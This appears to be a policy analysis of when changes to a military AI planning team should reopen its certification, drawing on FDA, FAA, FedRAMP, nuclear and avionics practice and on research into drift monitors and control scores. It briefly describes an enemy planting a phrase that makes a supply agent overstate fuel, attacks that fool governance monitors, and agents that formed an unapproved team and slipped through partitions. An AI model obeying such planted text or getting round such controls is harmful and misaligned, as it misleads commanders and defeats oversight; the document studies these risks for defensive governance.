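The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device. A manufacturer normally has to file a new marketing submission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer describe future changes in an earlier submission, so that the FDA can authorise them with the device.

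The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 edition recommends the same three parts. The details below come from that earlier edition, so a manufacturer should check them against the current one.

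- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will receive them. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update. It links each change to a test with a pass mark fixed in advance.
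- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests address the risks. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a summary of the 2025 edition, it has to consider the changes cumulatively as well as one at a time.

Suppose the FDA has authorised a company's software to look for skin cancer in photographs from one make of camera. The company's plan could include other cameras that produce the same type of image, since the FDA gives new makes and models of imaging equipment as an example of a suitable change. The protocol might require the software to detect at least 90% of cancers in photographs from each new camera, overall and in each group of patients.

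If the software detects 93% with a new camera, the company can release the update, revise the labelling and record what it did without a new submission. If it detects only 87%, the company can't release the update under the plan, though it may leave that camera unsupported. If it released the update anyway, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and could seek to seize it.

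The plan can't change what the device is for. The FDA also thinks most changes to the device's indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is meant for, would be difficult to assess in advance. Revising the plan will usually require a new submission. Under the strictest approval route, the law requires the FDA to refuse a plan if the manufacturer's production controls don't meet the agency's quality rules. The FDA relies on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly and competently, so a headquarters that wanted the same freedom would need a trustworthy test staff before it made its first change.

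A plan of this kind could suit some replacements in the planning team. For example, an authority could agree in advance that the headquarters may install a new version of the supply agent, with the same tools and output format, if the whole team then passes a fixed set of planning problems. The description of changes would be harder to write for the commercial models that the Pentagon wants to deploy within 30 days of release. They wouldn't exist yet when the authority approves the plan, so the plan could describe them only by their role and the tests they must pass.

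Whether a test is enough depends on how well testers know the possible failures. The skin-cancer software can miss a cancer or raise a false alarm, and a fixed test can measure both. Shao and colleagues' orchestrator abandoned a working method as soon as a new specialist became available. That kind of failure is much harder to anticipate, and a pass mark protects against it only if somebody thought to score it. The air-defence agent would also give the team a new subject to advise on, which is closer to a change of indication than to a new camera.

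Advance approval is spreading, though. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how agencies may adopt such plans. But regulators have not settled how to treat generative AI, the kind of model behind most agents. American and British officials are still discussing frameworks better suited to it, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. Medical regulators therefore have a well-developed procedure for software with narrow outputs, but much less experience with software that produces free text.

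### Sorting changes to aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Its regulations class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. Minor changes can go through a simpler approval process.

The changed-product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, then determines which edition of the safety standards applies to a change. eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations* normally requires the applicant to show that the change and the areas it affects meet the latest standards. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the applicant may use earlier standards. The applicant must still show compliance with those standards, so the finding does not exempt the change from testing.

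A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the applicant needs a new certificate, rather than an amendment to the old one, if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to carry out a "substantially complete investigation" of the design.

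A company that converts an airliner to carry freight removes the seats, strengthens the floor and cuts a large cargo door in the side. The FAA would probably classify this change as significant, since the door alters the structure and the aircraft was certified on the assumption that it would carry passengers. The door, floor and fire protection would then have to meet the latest standards. The engines could stay under the older standards if the FAA agreed that the conversion did not affect them. The company could also use older standards for an affected part if the latest ones were impractical or would add little to safety.

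This arrangement saves work because the applicant doesn't have to certify the whole aircraft again. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) states that the purpose is to evaluate the proposed change and its effect on the product. Someone still has to identify the affected area correctly. Engineers can trace how a door changes the loads on the fuselage around it, but they may have to run the planning team to learn how an air-defence agent changes the orchestrator's instructions to the rest of the team.

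The Boeing 737 MAX shows that even aircraft engineers and regulators can draw this boundary in the wrong place. The FAA approved it in 2017 as a change to a design from the 1960s. Its larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing gave MCAS much more control over the tail. Once the aircraft entered service, one faulty sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

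In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examined the certification and recommended revising the changed-product rules so that every change is evaluated as part of the whole aircraft. The crashes support part of the reopening rule's reasoning, because a review confined to the changed part missed how that part would behave among the others. They don't prove that sorting changes is a mistake, since they had several causes, including what pilots knew about the software.

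The FAA had already found that a series of small changes could add up. Its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, which introduced the rule, explained that by 2000 completely new designs had become rarer and old designs with multiple changes more common. The FAA therefore considers each change together with all previous relevant design changes. A headquarters could do the same only if it kept a reliable history of its AI team, including edits to agents' instructions and memory that do not appear on an organisation chart.

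Testing whether the certification's assumptions still hold would suit the planning team particularly well, because a roster change does harm by invalidating the argument that old results apply to current use. Anyone applying the test would need a written list of those assumptions. Aircraft makers have decades of standards to help them write one, but an agent's dependence on another agent's vocabulary may not appear on any existing list.

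### Sorting changes to cloud services

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses the security of cloud services that US agencies use. Providers used to need permission to make significant changes. In February 2026, FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) announced that providers could notify the government instead. In June, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) set out detailed rules, which certified services must follow from January 2027, with grace periods.

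The provider does the sorting.

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Ordinary software patches; extra server capacity | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing government data to new services | Notify customers and other necessary parties within 10 business days of finishing |
| Transformative | A new AI capability that affects government data in a different way | Give notice 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again after finishing and after verification |
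| Change of certification class | Moving the whole service to a different security class | Undergo a new assessment |

The provider has to explain how it classified each change, name the person who approved the change and keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. This system relies on the provider's honesty, but a provider that has lost FedRAMP's confidence may have to seek approval in advance under a corrective action plan.

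If the planning team ran on a cloud service under these rules, how adding the air-defence agent was categorised would depend mainly on where its data went. Running the agent on an AI service that FedRAMP had already assessed, with no new exposure of government data, would probably be an adaptive change. The provider could add the agent first and report it up to two weeks later, after verifying that existing functions still worked. Sending intelligence reports to a new outside company would probably make the change transformative and require six weeks' notice, even if the agent produced the same advice.

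These categories make sense for protecting data, because the risk depends heavily on who can reach the data. The quality of a team's plans has no equally simple indicator. In Emde and colleagues' experiments, the same model swap made a defender safer in one framework and less safe in another. A headquarters that sorted changes by appearance would have put the swap in the same category both times.

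Sorting changes by significance saves effort only if classifying a change takes less work than testing it. If the headquarters has to run the whole team to find out whether a new agent is significant, it has already done much of the work that sorting was supposed to avoid. Sorting is more useful for changes whose effects engineers can predict from the design, such as adding server capacity or removing an agent's permission to send messages.

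### Reviewing the whole system at intervals

Nuclear power plants operate for decades while their owners replace parts, revise procedures and retrain staff. Regulators assess important modifications as they arise, and many also require a periodic safety review, usually every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2013 guide, SSG-25, organises this review around 14 safety factors, including the plant's design, its actual condition, ageing, procedures, human factors and experience from other plants.

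The operator compares each factor with current standards and practices, then considers all the findings together in a global assessment. A weakness in training might be acceptable alone but not in a plant with ageing alarms. The operator proposes improvements, and the regulator decides whether the plant may continue to run and on what conditions. The guide is international advice, so a review is compulsory only where national law or a licence requires it.

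A periodic review can catch problems that checks of individual changes miss. Suppose a plant's emergency generator can supply 6,000 kilowatts, and the original equipment needs 5,500. Over ten years, engineers make eight improvements that each add 70 kilowatts. Each addition is little more than 1% of the generator's capacity, so a rule that ignored additions below 2% would let them all through. The total is now 6,060 kilowatts, 60 more than the generator can supply. A periodic review would recalculate the whole load and find the shortfall. A well-run plant would keep a running total of electrical load anyway, but it has no such total for effects like the confusion that eight revised procedures might cause.

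The same problem can arise when testers compare each version of an agent team only with the version before it. Suppose the planning team fails on 5% of problems, and the headquarters accepts any change that raises this rate by less than five percentage points. After four changes, each just inside the margin, the team could fail on almost 25% of problems and still have passed every test. Comparing every version with the last fully certified team would keep the failure rate below 10%.

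American medical device law has a related safeguard for the many new devices that reach the market through comparison with an earlier device. If the earlier device has changed under an authorised plan, the FDA requires a comparison with the version it cleared or approved before those changes. The changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

A periodic review also doesn't depend on anyone declaring a change. If reviewers traced the planning team's actual connections instead of checking only its configuration records, they would probably find an undeclared link such as the folder it shares with the convoy team.

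The ten-year interval suits equipment that ages slowly and shows signs of wear as it does. An agent team may change its models several times a year, and its memory changes every day. A monthly full review would mean scoring 435 plans each time, which would occupy more than one experienced officer full time.

Richard and colleagues suggest a less demanding check that could run between reviews. The headquarters would keep a frozen copy of the team as certified, with its original models, settings and starting memory. It would periodically give this copy a sample of the problems the working team had faced, then measure how far the two had diverged. This could reveal gradual drift, but a difference would not show which team was right, because the working team might have newer information, such as a blocked road, that the frozen copy lacked.

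### Certifying in modules

Older aircraft often had a separate computer for each function. In integrated modular avionics, several programs share a computer. Through partitioning, the operating system gives each program its own memory and fixed periods of processor time. If the program that draws the map crashes, it shouldn't be able to overwrite the fuel program's data or use up the fuel program's time.

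Partitioning lets engineers reuse evidence. Under guidance from RTCA, an American standards body, they can gain acceptance for a computing module or an application separately and use that evidence in later approvals. This reduces the work of assessing the whole system, but even with strict interfaces, they still have to assess the integrated system and its installation in the aircraft.

The Industrial Avionics Working Group, a group of companies in the British avionics industry, applied similar thinking to the safety argument. In its modular software safety case, the argument for each module lists what the module guarantees and what it depends on other modules to provide. A contract records which guarantee satisfies which dependency, much as in assume-guarantee reasoning. When a module changes, engineers check whether it still provides the guarantees in its contracts. If it does, they can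 usually leave the arguments for the other modules unchanged. If it doesn't, they reassess the modules that relied on the broken contract.

Suppose the map program has 20 milliseconds in each cycle of a shared processor, and an update raises its longest running time from 15 to 18. The program still fits, so the timing evidence for the fuel program remains valid, and engineers can concentrate on the map and the data it exchanges. If the update needed 25 milliseconds, engineers would have to shorten another program's time or move it to a different part of the cycle. The change would then affect every program whose timing had moved.

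How much work the modular approach saves depends on how often changes spread beyond one module. Suppose a safety case has ten equal modules and reassessing all of them takes ten units of work. A contained change takes two units, one for the module and one for its connections. If every change is contained, the modular approach saves 80% of the work. If one change in four forces a full reassessment, the average rises to four units and the saving falls to 60%. If three in four do, the average is eight units and the saving is only 20%, before counting the work of writing the contracts. The experiments on agent teams don't show which of these cases is most realistic for a headquarters.

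Some contracts would work for the planning team, such as an enforced rule that no subagent can send a strike order. Richard and colleagues describe a related design in which engineers freeze the parts of a system that take action and let other parts, such as memory, adapt. Evidence about the frozen parts would stay valid for longer, though new memories could still lead those parts to take a permitted action at the wrong time.

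As with the shared table of brigade positions, enforcement would not catch content that is well formed but wrong. Aircraft engineers deal with such errors by specifying exactly what each data field means and testing it. Far less can be specified this way when a supply agent writes a paragraph about "adequate" fuel.

Agents that run on the same model also all depend on that model, even when they are partitioned from one another. Programs on an avionics computer similarly all depend on its operating system. Engineers therefore hold the operating system to the standard of the most critical program it supports, and change it rarely and carefully. A headquarters whose supplier replaces the shared model every few months can't treat its agents as independent modules, even if their permissions and memories are completely separate.

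### Adding an adversary

An enemy would make all of this harder. An opposing force that learned which planning problems the headquarters used as tests could look for situations the tests left out, whereas skin cancer does not adapt to the pass marks in a manufacturer's plan. The FDA recommends publishing a summary of the planned changes and test methods so that users can understand them, but a military plan would probably have to stay secret. That would also prevent outside experts from finding its mistakes.

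An enemy can also take a system outside the conditions its certificate covers. Richard and colleagues discuss this problem in relation to automated driving, where developers define the weather, roads and speeds for which a vehicle is suitable. Such conditions are harder to define for command and control because an opponent contests it. A commander might approve the planning team only for campaigns with reliable communications, and the enemy could then jam the radios. Similarly, a partition that stops accidental interference may not stop someone who is searching for a gap. The agents in the OpenAI incident found such a gap even though no enemy was helping them.

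Cloud computing is a strong counterexample to the idea that the threat of attack favours stricter approval of every change. Attackers constantly probe cloud services, yet FedRAMP has replaced permission with notification for most significant changes. Routine security patches need no notice at all. In an emergency, a provider may make even a transformative change immediately, then notify everyone and complete the assessment afterwards. If a provider had to wait for permission to fix a vulnerability, attackers could keep exploiting it.

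The planning team could need the same freedom. Suppose the headquarters discovers that the enemy can plant a phrase in intercepted messages that makes the supply agent overstate fuel stocks. Keeping the certified team together until testers finish would be more dangerous than removing the agent that night. But staff would then need to do the agent's work, because the other agents may depend on its answers, and check the remaining team's plans until someone had tested that team. An emergency replacement with wider permissions would be harder to justify, since the headquarters can correct a bad fuel estimate before the convoy leaves but can't undo a missile strike on the wrong building.

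## Proposals for deciding which team changes reopen certification

Under the rule that Richard and colleagues propose, changing a team's roster reopens certification of the whole team. This would apply, for example, when a headquarters removes a deceived supply agent overnight. Few people would object to a review after such a drastic step, but it is less clear whether every change to a team should require the same review. Richard and colleagues mention several ways to sort the cases, including rules that screen declared updates and a trigger based on measured behaviour, but they don't choose between them.

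### Three possible triggers

A declared-change trigger reopens certification whenever someone declares that an agent has been added, removed, replaced or rearranged. Anyone who wants to keep relying on the old certificate has to show that it still applies. The main risk is wasted work, because many changes do no harm. The trigger also misses undeclared changes, such as a supplier's silent update to a shared model. Because every declaration leads to a review, units have a reason to declare fewer changes.

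A significance trigger reopens certification only after changes that someone judges important. In doubtful cases, the rule may require either the team's owner to show that the change is minor or a tester to show that it is major. If the burden of proof is on the tester, the owner can keep using the changed team until the tester succeeds. Either way, the main risk is approving a harmful change because it looked small.

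A behaviour trigger reopens certification when some measure of the team's behaviour passes a threshold, whether or not the roster has changed. The team's certificate stands until monitors have collected evidence against it, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict the team. This trigger can catch undeclared changes, but only after the team has already behaved differently for some time. Ordinary variation in behaviour can also set it off.

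The delay can be long. Suppose staff score every plan in batches of 50 and reopen certification if more than five plans in a batch fail. If the team's failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, each batch has about a 38% chance of reopening certification. On average, the team would produce about 130 plans before that happened, 13 of them flawed. A team whose failure rate stayed at 5% would still have its certification reopened by about 4% of batches, or about twice a year if it produced 50 plans a week. Lowering the threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

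### Five changes under each trigger

The table below is illustrative and does not describe any existing policy. It starts from the certified planning team, which has an orchestrator and three subagents. The certifying authority is the official who approved that team.

| Change | Declared-change trigger | Significance trigger | Behaviour trigger | Use during reassessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
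| A fourth planning subagent joins | Reopens | Reopens, because the orchestrator must divide the work differently | Reopens only after enough unusual or failed plans | Continue with the old team and try the new one alongside it | Certifying authority |
| A new model takes over the same role | Reopens if someone declares it | Reopens unless an approved change plan covers it | May reopen even if the new model is better | Continue with the old model; restrict use if the supplier has withdrawn it | Certifying authority; commander sets any restrictions |
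| The team loses an agent in combat | Reopens | Depends on whether another agent can do the same job | May reopen too late | Restrict; stop if the team has lost an essential check | Commander, within limits set in advance |
| A coalition partner's system joins | Reopens | Reopens | Has no record of joint behaviour for comparison | Stop joint planning for real operations; national teams continue | Coalition commander and each nation's authority |
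| The orchestrator creates a temporary subagent | Reopens, perhaps many times a day | Reopens only if the subagent falls outside an approved template | Reopens if the whole team's behaviour shifts | Continue within the template; block anything else | A program, applying the certifying authority's limits |

Adding a subagent is the easiest case because the tested team still exists. The headquarters can act on the three-agent team's plans while the four-agent team works on the same problems in parallel. With a behaviour trigger alone, the commander could collect evidence about the untested team only by relying on it.

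Replacing a model is similar as long as the old model remains available. If it doesn't, the commander could limit the new agent to problems where staff can easily check its answers.

When an agent is lost in combat, the commander can't go back to a tested team, so the right response depends largely on what that agent did. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, gives the example of identical drones that map a large area. If one drone is missing, the others may be able to divide its share among themselves. A team of specialists, the article argues, can't meet its common goal effectively without each member. The planning team is closer to a team of specialists. If it lost the supply agent, staff officers could estimate supplies by hand and the commander could keep using the rest of the team. If it lost an agent that checked plans for contradictions,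 the commander should stop using the plans until someone took over the checking.

In the coalition case, a commander can refuse to connect a partner's system or can disconnect it later, but presumably can't waive another nation's restrictions on it. Since each nation planned without the joint system the day before, pausing joint planning would usually do less harm than acting on an untested joint plan.

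No official could approve every temporary subagent by hand. The certifying authority could instead approve a template that fixes the subagent's model, tools, permissions and maximum lifetime. Certification would reopen only if the template changed, not each time a subagent was created from it. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a hypothetical emergency in which an orchestrator creates a coordinator for hazardous materials while the response is under way. An audit trail lets reviewers reconstruct afterwards why the orchestrator did so. Such a record would help the headquarters improve its template, but it comes too late to show that the new subagent was safe to use.

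### What a team may do in the meantime

The decision to keep using a changed team during a reassessment should depend largely on whether the headquarters can return to a tested team and whether staff can correct a mistake before it does harm. A changed team could therefore keep drafting supply plans while staff officers independently checked its strike options.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that evidence about an agent's behaviour can lead to a decision about one action without changing the agent's overall authority. This approach would suit a planning team whose air-defence advice looks doubtful but whose other work does not. The paper also treats unexpected behaviour as evidence to assess, not automatically as a failure.

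A restricted team also needs a way to regain authority. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) proposes withdrawing authority at once and restoring it cautiously, and compares this policy with four others in simulations. The policy restricted the agent immediately after a sudden deterioration, but when conditions recovered, it restored authority sooner than a policy that treated increases and decreases alike. More of its increases also came while trust was still below the chosen threshold. An asymmetric rule can therefore be less cautious in practice than it sounds, and a headquarters should test its own rule for restoring authority before relying on it.

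Richard and colleagues also want any uncertainty that tests can't resolve to have an assigned owner and an expiry condition. For the planning team, the commander might sign a permission to use the untested four-agent team for one operation, ending after 72 hours. Without an end date, the exception could easily become permanent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of reported failures, identifies this as a recurring problem with AI agents, in which a permission remains available after the conditions that justified it have changed.

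### Finding out that a team has changed

A declared-change trigger needs a reliable record of what the team contains. In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) propose one based on the software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. Their version also records what each agent may do: its tools, credentials and memory, which of its actions need human approval, and how it delegates work or shares memory with other agents.

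A program compares two versions of the record and reports the differences. To avoid disclosing an agent's instructions, the record stores only a hash of them, a short code computed from the text. Changing even one word changes the hash, so the comparison would catch edits to the instructions that leave the organisation chart unchanged.

Dutta and Moharir wrote records for 13 open-source agent systems and introduced 33 artificial changes, such as adding a tool, widening a permission, removing an approval step or switching off logging. The program that compares records identified the type of change correctly every time. Because the researchers made the changes directly in the records, this result shows only that the format can represent such changes and that the program can compare two files, not that a record will match the team in use.

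The record covers only declared authority, so it doesn't replace logs of what agents do. If a specialist gave the strike agent a new tool and forgot to update the record, the program would find no difference. The record also wouldn't have revealed the team that formed by itself at OpenAI in July 2026. A headquarters would have to compare the record regularly with the running system, using logs that the agents can't alter.

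The same record could also support a significance trigger, with a headquarters reopening certification when a change raised an agent's risk score by more than a set amount. Dutta and Moharir calculate such a score from an agent's autonomy, its most dangerous tool, the sensitivity of its data, its outside connections, its memory and any weaknesses in its safeguards. But the ranking of the agents depends partly on the scoring method. When they used a different method, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73. They also say that the cut-offs between risk categories still need human calibration. Like a security authorization, the score would also miss a change that made plans worse without giving any agent more power.

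### Approving many possible teams at once

Certifiers could also approve a family of teams instead of one fixed team. For example, the orchestrator and its three subagents might form a permanent core, with four optional specialists that the headquarters can switch on or off, giving 2⁴ = 16 permitted teams. The headquarters could switch between these teams without reopening certification, but adding a fifth specialist would reopen it.

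The difficulty is deciding how much to test each team in the family. For one team, 299 clean runs would support a serious-failure rate below 1%. Spread over 16 teams, the same number of runs gives each team about 19. Those runs would support the 1% claim only as an average across the teams, and only if the headquarters used the teams in the same proportions as the testers did. For any particular team, 19 clean runs support a rate below about 15%. Showing a rate below 1% for each team separately would take 4,784 clean runs.

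Testers could run far fewer tests if they could assume that similar teams fail at similar rates. But the reopening rule is based on doubt about this kind of assumption, and Richard and colleagues list as an open problem whether methods for reasoning about composition can support teams that rearrange themselves. Testing a small family of teams is more realistic. Perhaps the most useful family would contain the full planning team and the versions with one subagent missing, because the headquarters could then lose a subagent in combat and still have a tested team.

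Conditional safety certificates, known as ConSerts, let machines check automatically whether a combination is acceptable. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering developed the idea for machines that connect while in use, such as a tractor and the implement it pulls. Engineers write and assess each machine's certificate in advance. The certificate lists the machine's guarantees, what it needs from its partners for each guarantee to hold, and any facts it has to check at the time. When two machines connect, a program checks these conditions to determine which guarantees currently apply.

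Suppose a coalition partner's system guarantees that its unit positions are no more than 10 minutes old while its satellite link works, and no more than an hour old otherwise. The coalition orchestrator needs positions less than 15 minutes old to schedule joint movements. The program would allow joint scheduling while the link works. If the link failed, it would withdraw that function and leave the rest of the system running. Engineers would have agreed on both conditions beforehand, so nobody would have to convene a review during an operation.

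This is assume-guarantee reasoning carried out in the field, and it has the same weakness when agents exchange free text. ConSerts could therefore determine whether two systems may exchange certain data or use certain functions, but they would provide much less evidence about whether the resulting plan is good.

### How well drift measures work

Some evidence suggests that agents can get worse without a declared change. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* classifies 695 incidents and attributes 56 of them, about 8%, to accumulated drift. In most of the 56, information retained from earlier exchanges moved the agent's behaviour in a direction the user had not requested. Because the data covers only incidents, the 8% figure doesn't measure how often agents drift in ordinary use.

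Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes an index that could serve as a behaviour trigger for teams. It combines 12 measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability:

ASI = 0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B

ASI stands for Agent Stability Index. R is the average of three measures of how consistently the agents respond, T covers their use of tools, and C covers their coordination, including how often they agree and how many messages a handover takes. B covers the length of their outputs, new kinds of error and how often humans have to intervene. The team's first 20 interactions are the baseline. The index is calculated over rolling windows of 50 interactions, and a value below 0.75 in three consecutive windows counts as drift.

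Averaging can hide a serious fault. If coordination collapsed completely (C = 0) while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would be exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold, so no alarm would sound. A real collapse would probably affect the other measures too, but a trigger meant for teams should not depend on that.

The baseline causes another problem after a roster change. If the headquarters added the air-defence agent and used the enlarged team's first 20 interactions as a new baseline, the index would compare the enlarged team with itself and miss the effect of the addition. With the old baseline, the index would count every difference as instability, including an improvement in the plans.

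Rath tested the index on 847 simulated workflows in business automation, finance and compliance. The simulation imitated the behaviour of older models, including GPT-4, and generated its own labels for correct answers. In systems that drifted, task success fell from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures may reflect the simulation's assumptions more than the behaviour of real agents. Rath did not run live agents or test what happens when a team gains or loses a member, and offers no evidence that a threshold of 0.75 separates acceptable teams from unacceptable ones. The index is a reasonable list of things to monitor, but that threshold does not justify suspending a military team.

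Richard and colleagues suggest having the rule refer to a class of indicators, so that officials could later substitute a better measure without rewriting the rule. This is sensible, but a new indicator could change which teams lose their approval, so someone would have to approve the substitution as carefully as the original threshold.

The frozen copy of the certified team, described earlier as a check between periodic reviews, would give a behaviour trigger a fixed point of comparison. Some monitors continually update their baseline for normal behaviour, which can reduce false alarms but may also let a slow decline become the new normal. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend pairing such monitors with a fixed reference. After a roster change, the frozen copy could also show how the old team would have handled a problem the new team has just faced.

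Richard and colleagues cite *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu and colleagues, 2026) for re-accreditation triggered by behaviour. That paper covers AI incidents in general and identifies the lack of robust monitoring and reporting as the most notable gap. A behaviour trigger depends on such monitoring, so for now it is safer as a backstop for undeclared changes than as a replacement for the other triggers.

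### What two military proposals say about membership

The Australian article describes a project that combines swarms of drones and ground robots with soldiers, mainly for surveillance. It sets out five principles for enlarging such teams safely, on agency, goals, information, communication and interdependence. For example, commanders should decide whether a swarm acts as one agent or many, identify which information is critical to safety, and map which members depend on one another.

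The map of dependencies could help officials apply a significance trigger. If no other agent can do the supply agent's job and two agents need its answers, removing it is significant, even if it is a small program. The article also warns that communication becomes harder to manage as a team grows, but it contains no rule for reassessing a team whose membership has changed. In its mapping example, the self-healing swarm redistributes the work after a loss, and the article sets no test for the smaller swarm. The article is conceptual and includes no trial of the five principles.

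*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) comes closer to dealing with lost members. Its framework measures how well humans control a group of military agents while it operates. Six scores cover, among other things, whether the agents interpret orders as intended, whether corrections change their behaviour, and what fraction respond properly. The overall Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six, so good results in other areas can't offset a collapse in one, as they can in Rath's index. This score determines what the agents may do.

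| Control Quality Score | Permitted activity |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Normal operations |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Normal activity with more frequent checks |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Self-preservation; a human must authorise each action |
| Below 0.2 | A predefined safe state, such as returning to base |

The commander carries out these responses, while procurement agencies set standards before purchase and national regulators audit compliance. When the score falls below 0.4, a program outside the agents removes their access to tools, so they can't avoid the restriction by arguing against it. A headquarters could apply similar steps to a team while its certification is open.

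Losing agents lowers the score that measures the fraction of agents responding. If a formation of eight drones loses one, the score is 0.875 and operations continue normally. If it loses four, the score is 0.5 and the drones may take only reversible actions. Sahoo's procedure would then isolate the unresponsive agents and re-form the others into a smaller group. If the score is then based only on the remaining four, it returns to 1, and the group could resume normal operations at half its original size. The procedure has no step for testing the smaller group first.

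The fraction also doesn't account for what each agent does. In a four-agent planning team, losing any one agent gives a score of 0.75, whether it is the collection agent or the orchestrator. Sahoo wants procurement agencies to deliberately compromise part of a swarm before approving it. Such tests could support continued use after a loss if they covered the particular agents lost. The framework has no procedure for agents that join.

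Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented surveillance mission, in which false sensor data lower the score from 0.92 to 0.58 before the commander restores control. The scenario shows how the parts fit together but can't establish that they would work, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibration with real data.

### Cost, evasion and attack

The most obvious objection to reopening certification often is that assurance takes time. The Australian article notes that even a few minutes spent on it can disturb an operation, and a full retest of a planning team could take weeks. The best reply is that work can continue while a certification is reopened. If the old team remains available, the headquarters only has to go without the hoped-for improvement during the delay. It could also test a week's changes together, so that one successful retest covered them all, although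 after a failure testers would have to find out which change or combination was responsible. This reply is weaker when the improvement is urgent, as it often was for Transportation Command during the war with Iran. Someone then has to accept the risk of using an untested team, and the rule at least makes clear who has done so.

Some orchestrators assemble a different team for every task, so certifying a particular roster arguably makes no sense. Certifiers can instead test the orchestrator's choice of agents as part of the system's behaviour. If it chooses freely during the tests, as it would in service, the results include the effects of its choices. The certificate would cover the orchestrator and the pool of agents and templates available to it, and a change to the pool would reopen certification. This works for average performance if the test problems resemble the real ones. It gives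 little assurance about a rare combination of agents that never came up in testing, so firm limits on what any temporary subagent may do would still be necessary.

Requiring a review of every removal might also encourage a unit to keep a faulty agent. Two provisions would reduce that incentive. The unit should be able to remove an agent immediately without permission and have the review afterwards. The discovery of a serious fault should also reopen certification, even if the unit keeps the agent, because the fault undermines the argument that the team was safe. A unit could still hide the fault, so inspectors would need access to independent logs.

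Removing the faulty supply agent may not remove its mistakes. Richard and colleagues warn that corrections are often hard to spread in current systems once information has reached several subagents and sessions. If the supply agent had overstated the available fuel in a shared memory, the other agents might keep using that figure after the agent was removed. The review should therefore trace what the agent wrote as well as test the team without it.

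The most serious military objection is that an enemy could learn the rule and jam or destroy a few agents to force a headquarters to suspend the rest. Sahoo describes a similar tactic, "denial-of-governance", in which an attacker feeds false data to the monitoring system to trigger unnecessary restrictions. Sahoo's countermeasures include hiding the exact thresholds, varying them at random within approved ranges, and practising such attacks in tests.

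Hidden thresholds make it harder to fake a failure, but they don't help when the enemy has really destroyed the supply agent. The better defence is to test depleted versions of the team before the campaign and agree what each may do. After a loss, the headquarters would then switch to a smaller team with known limits instead of stopping all its planning. For losses that nobody tested, the commander could restrict the remaining agents to work that staff can check. The enemy would also gain less from forcing a suspension if staff regularly practised planning without the agents.
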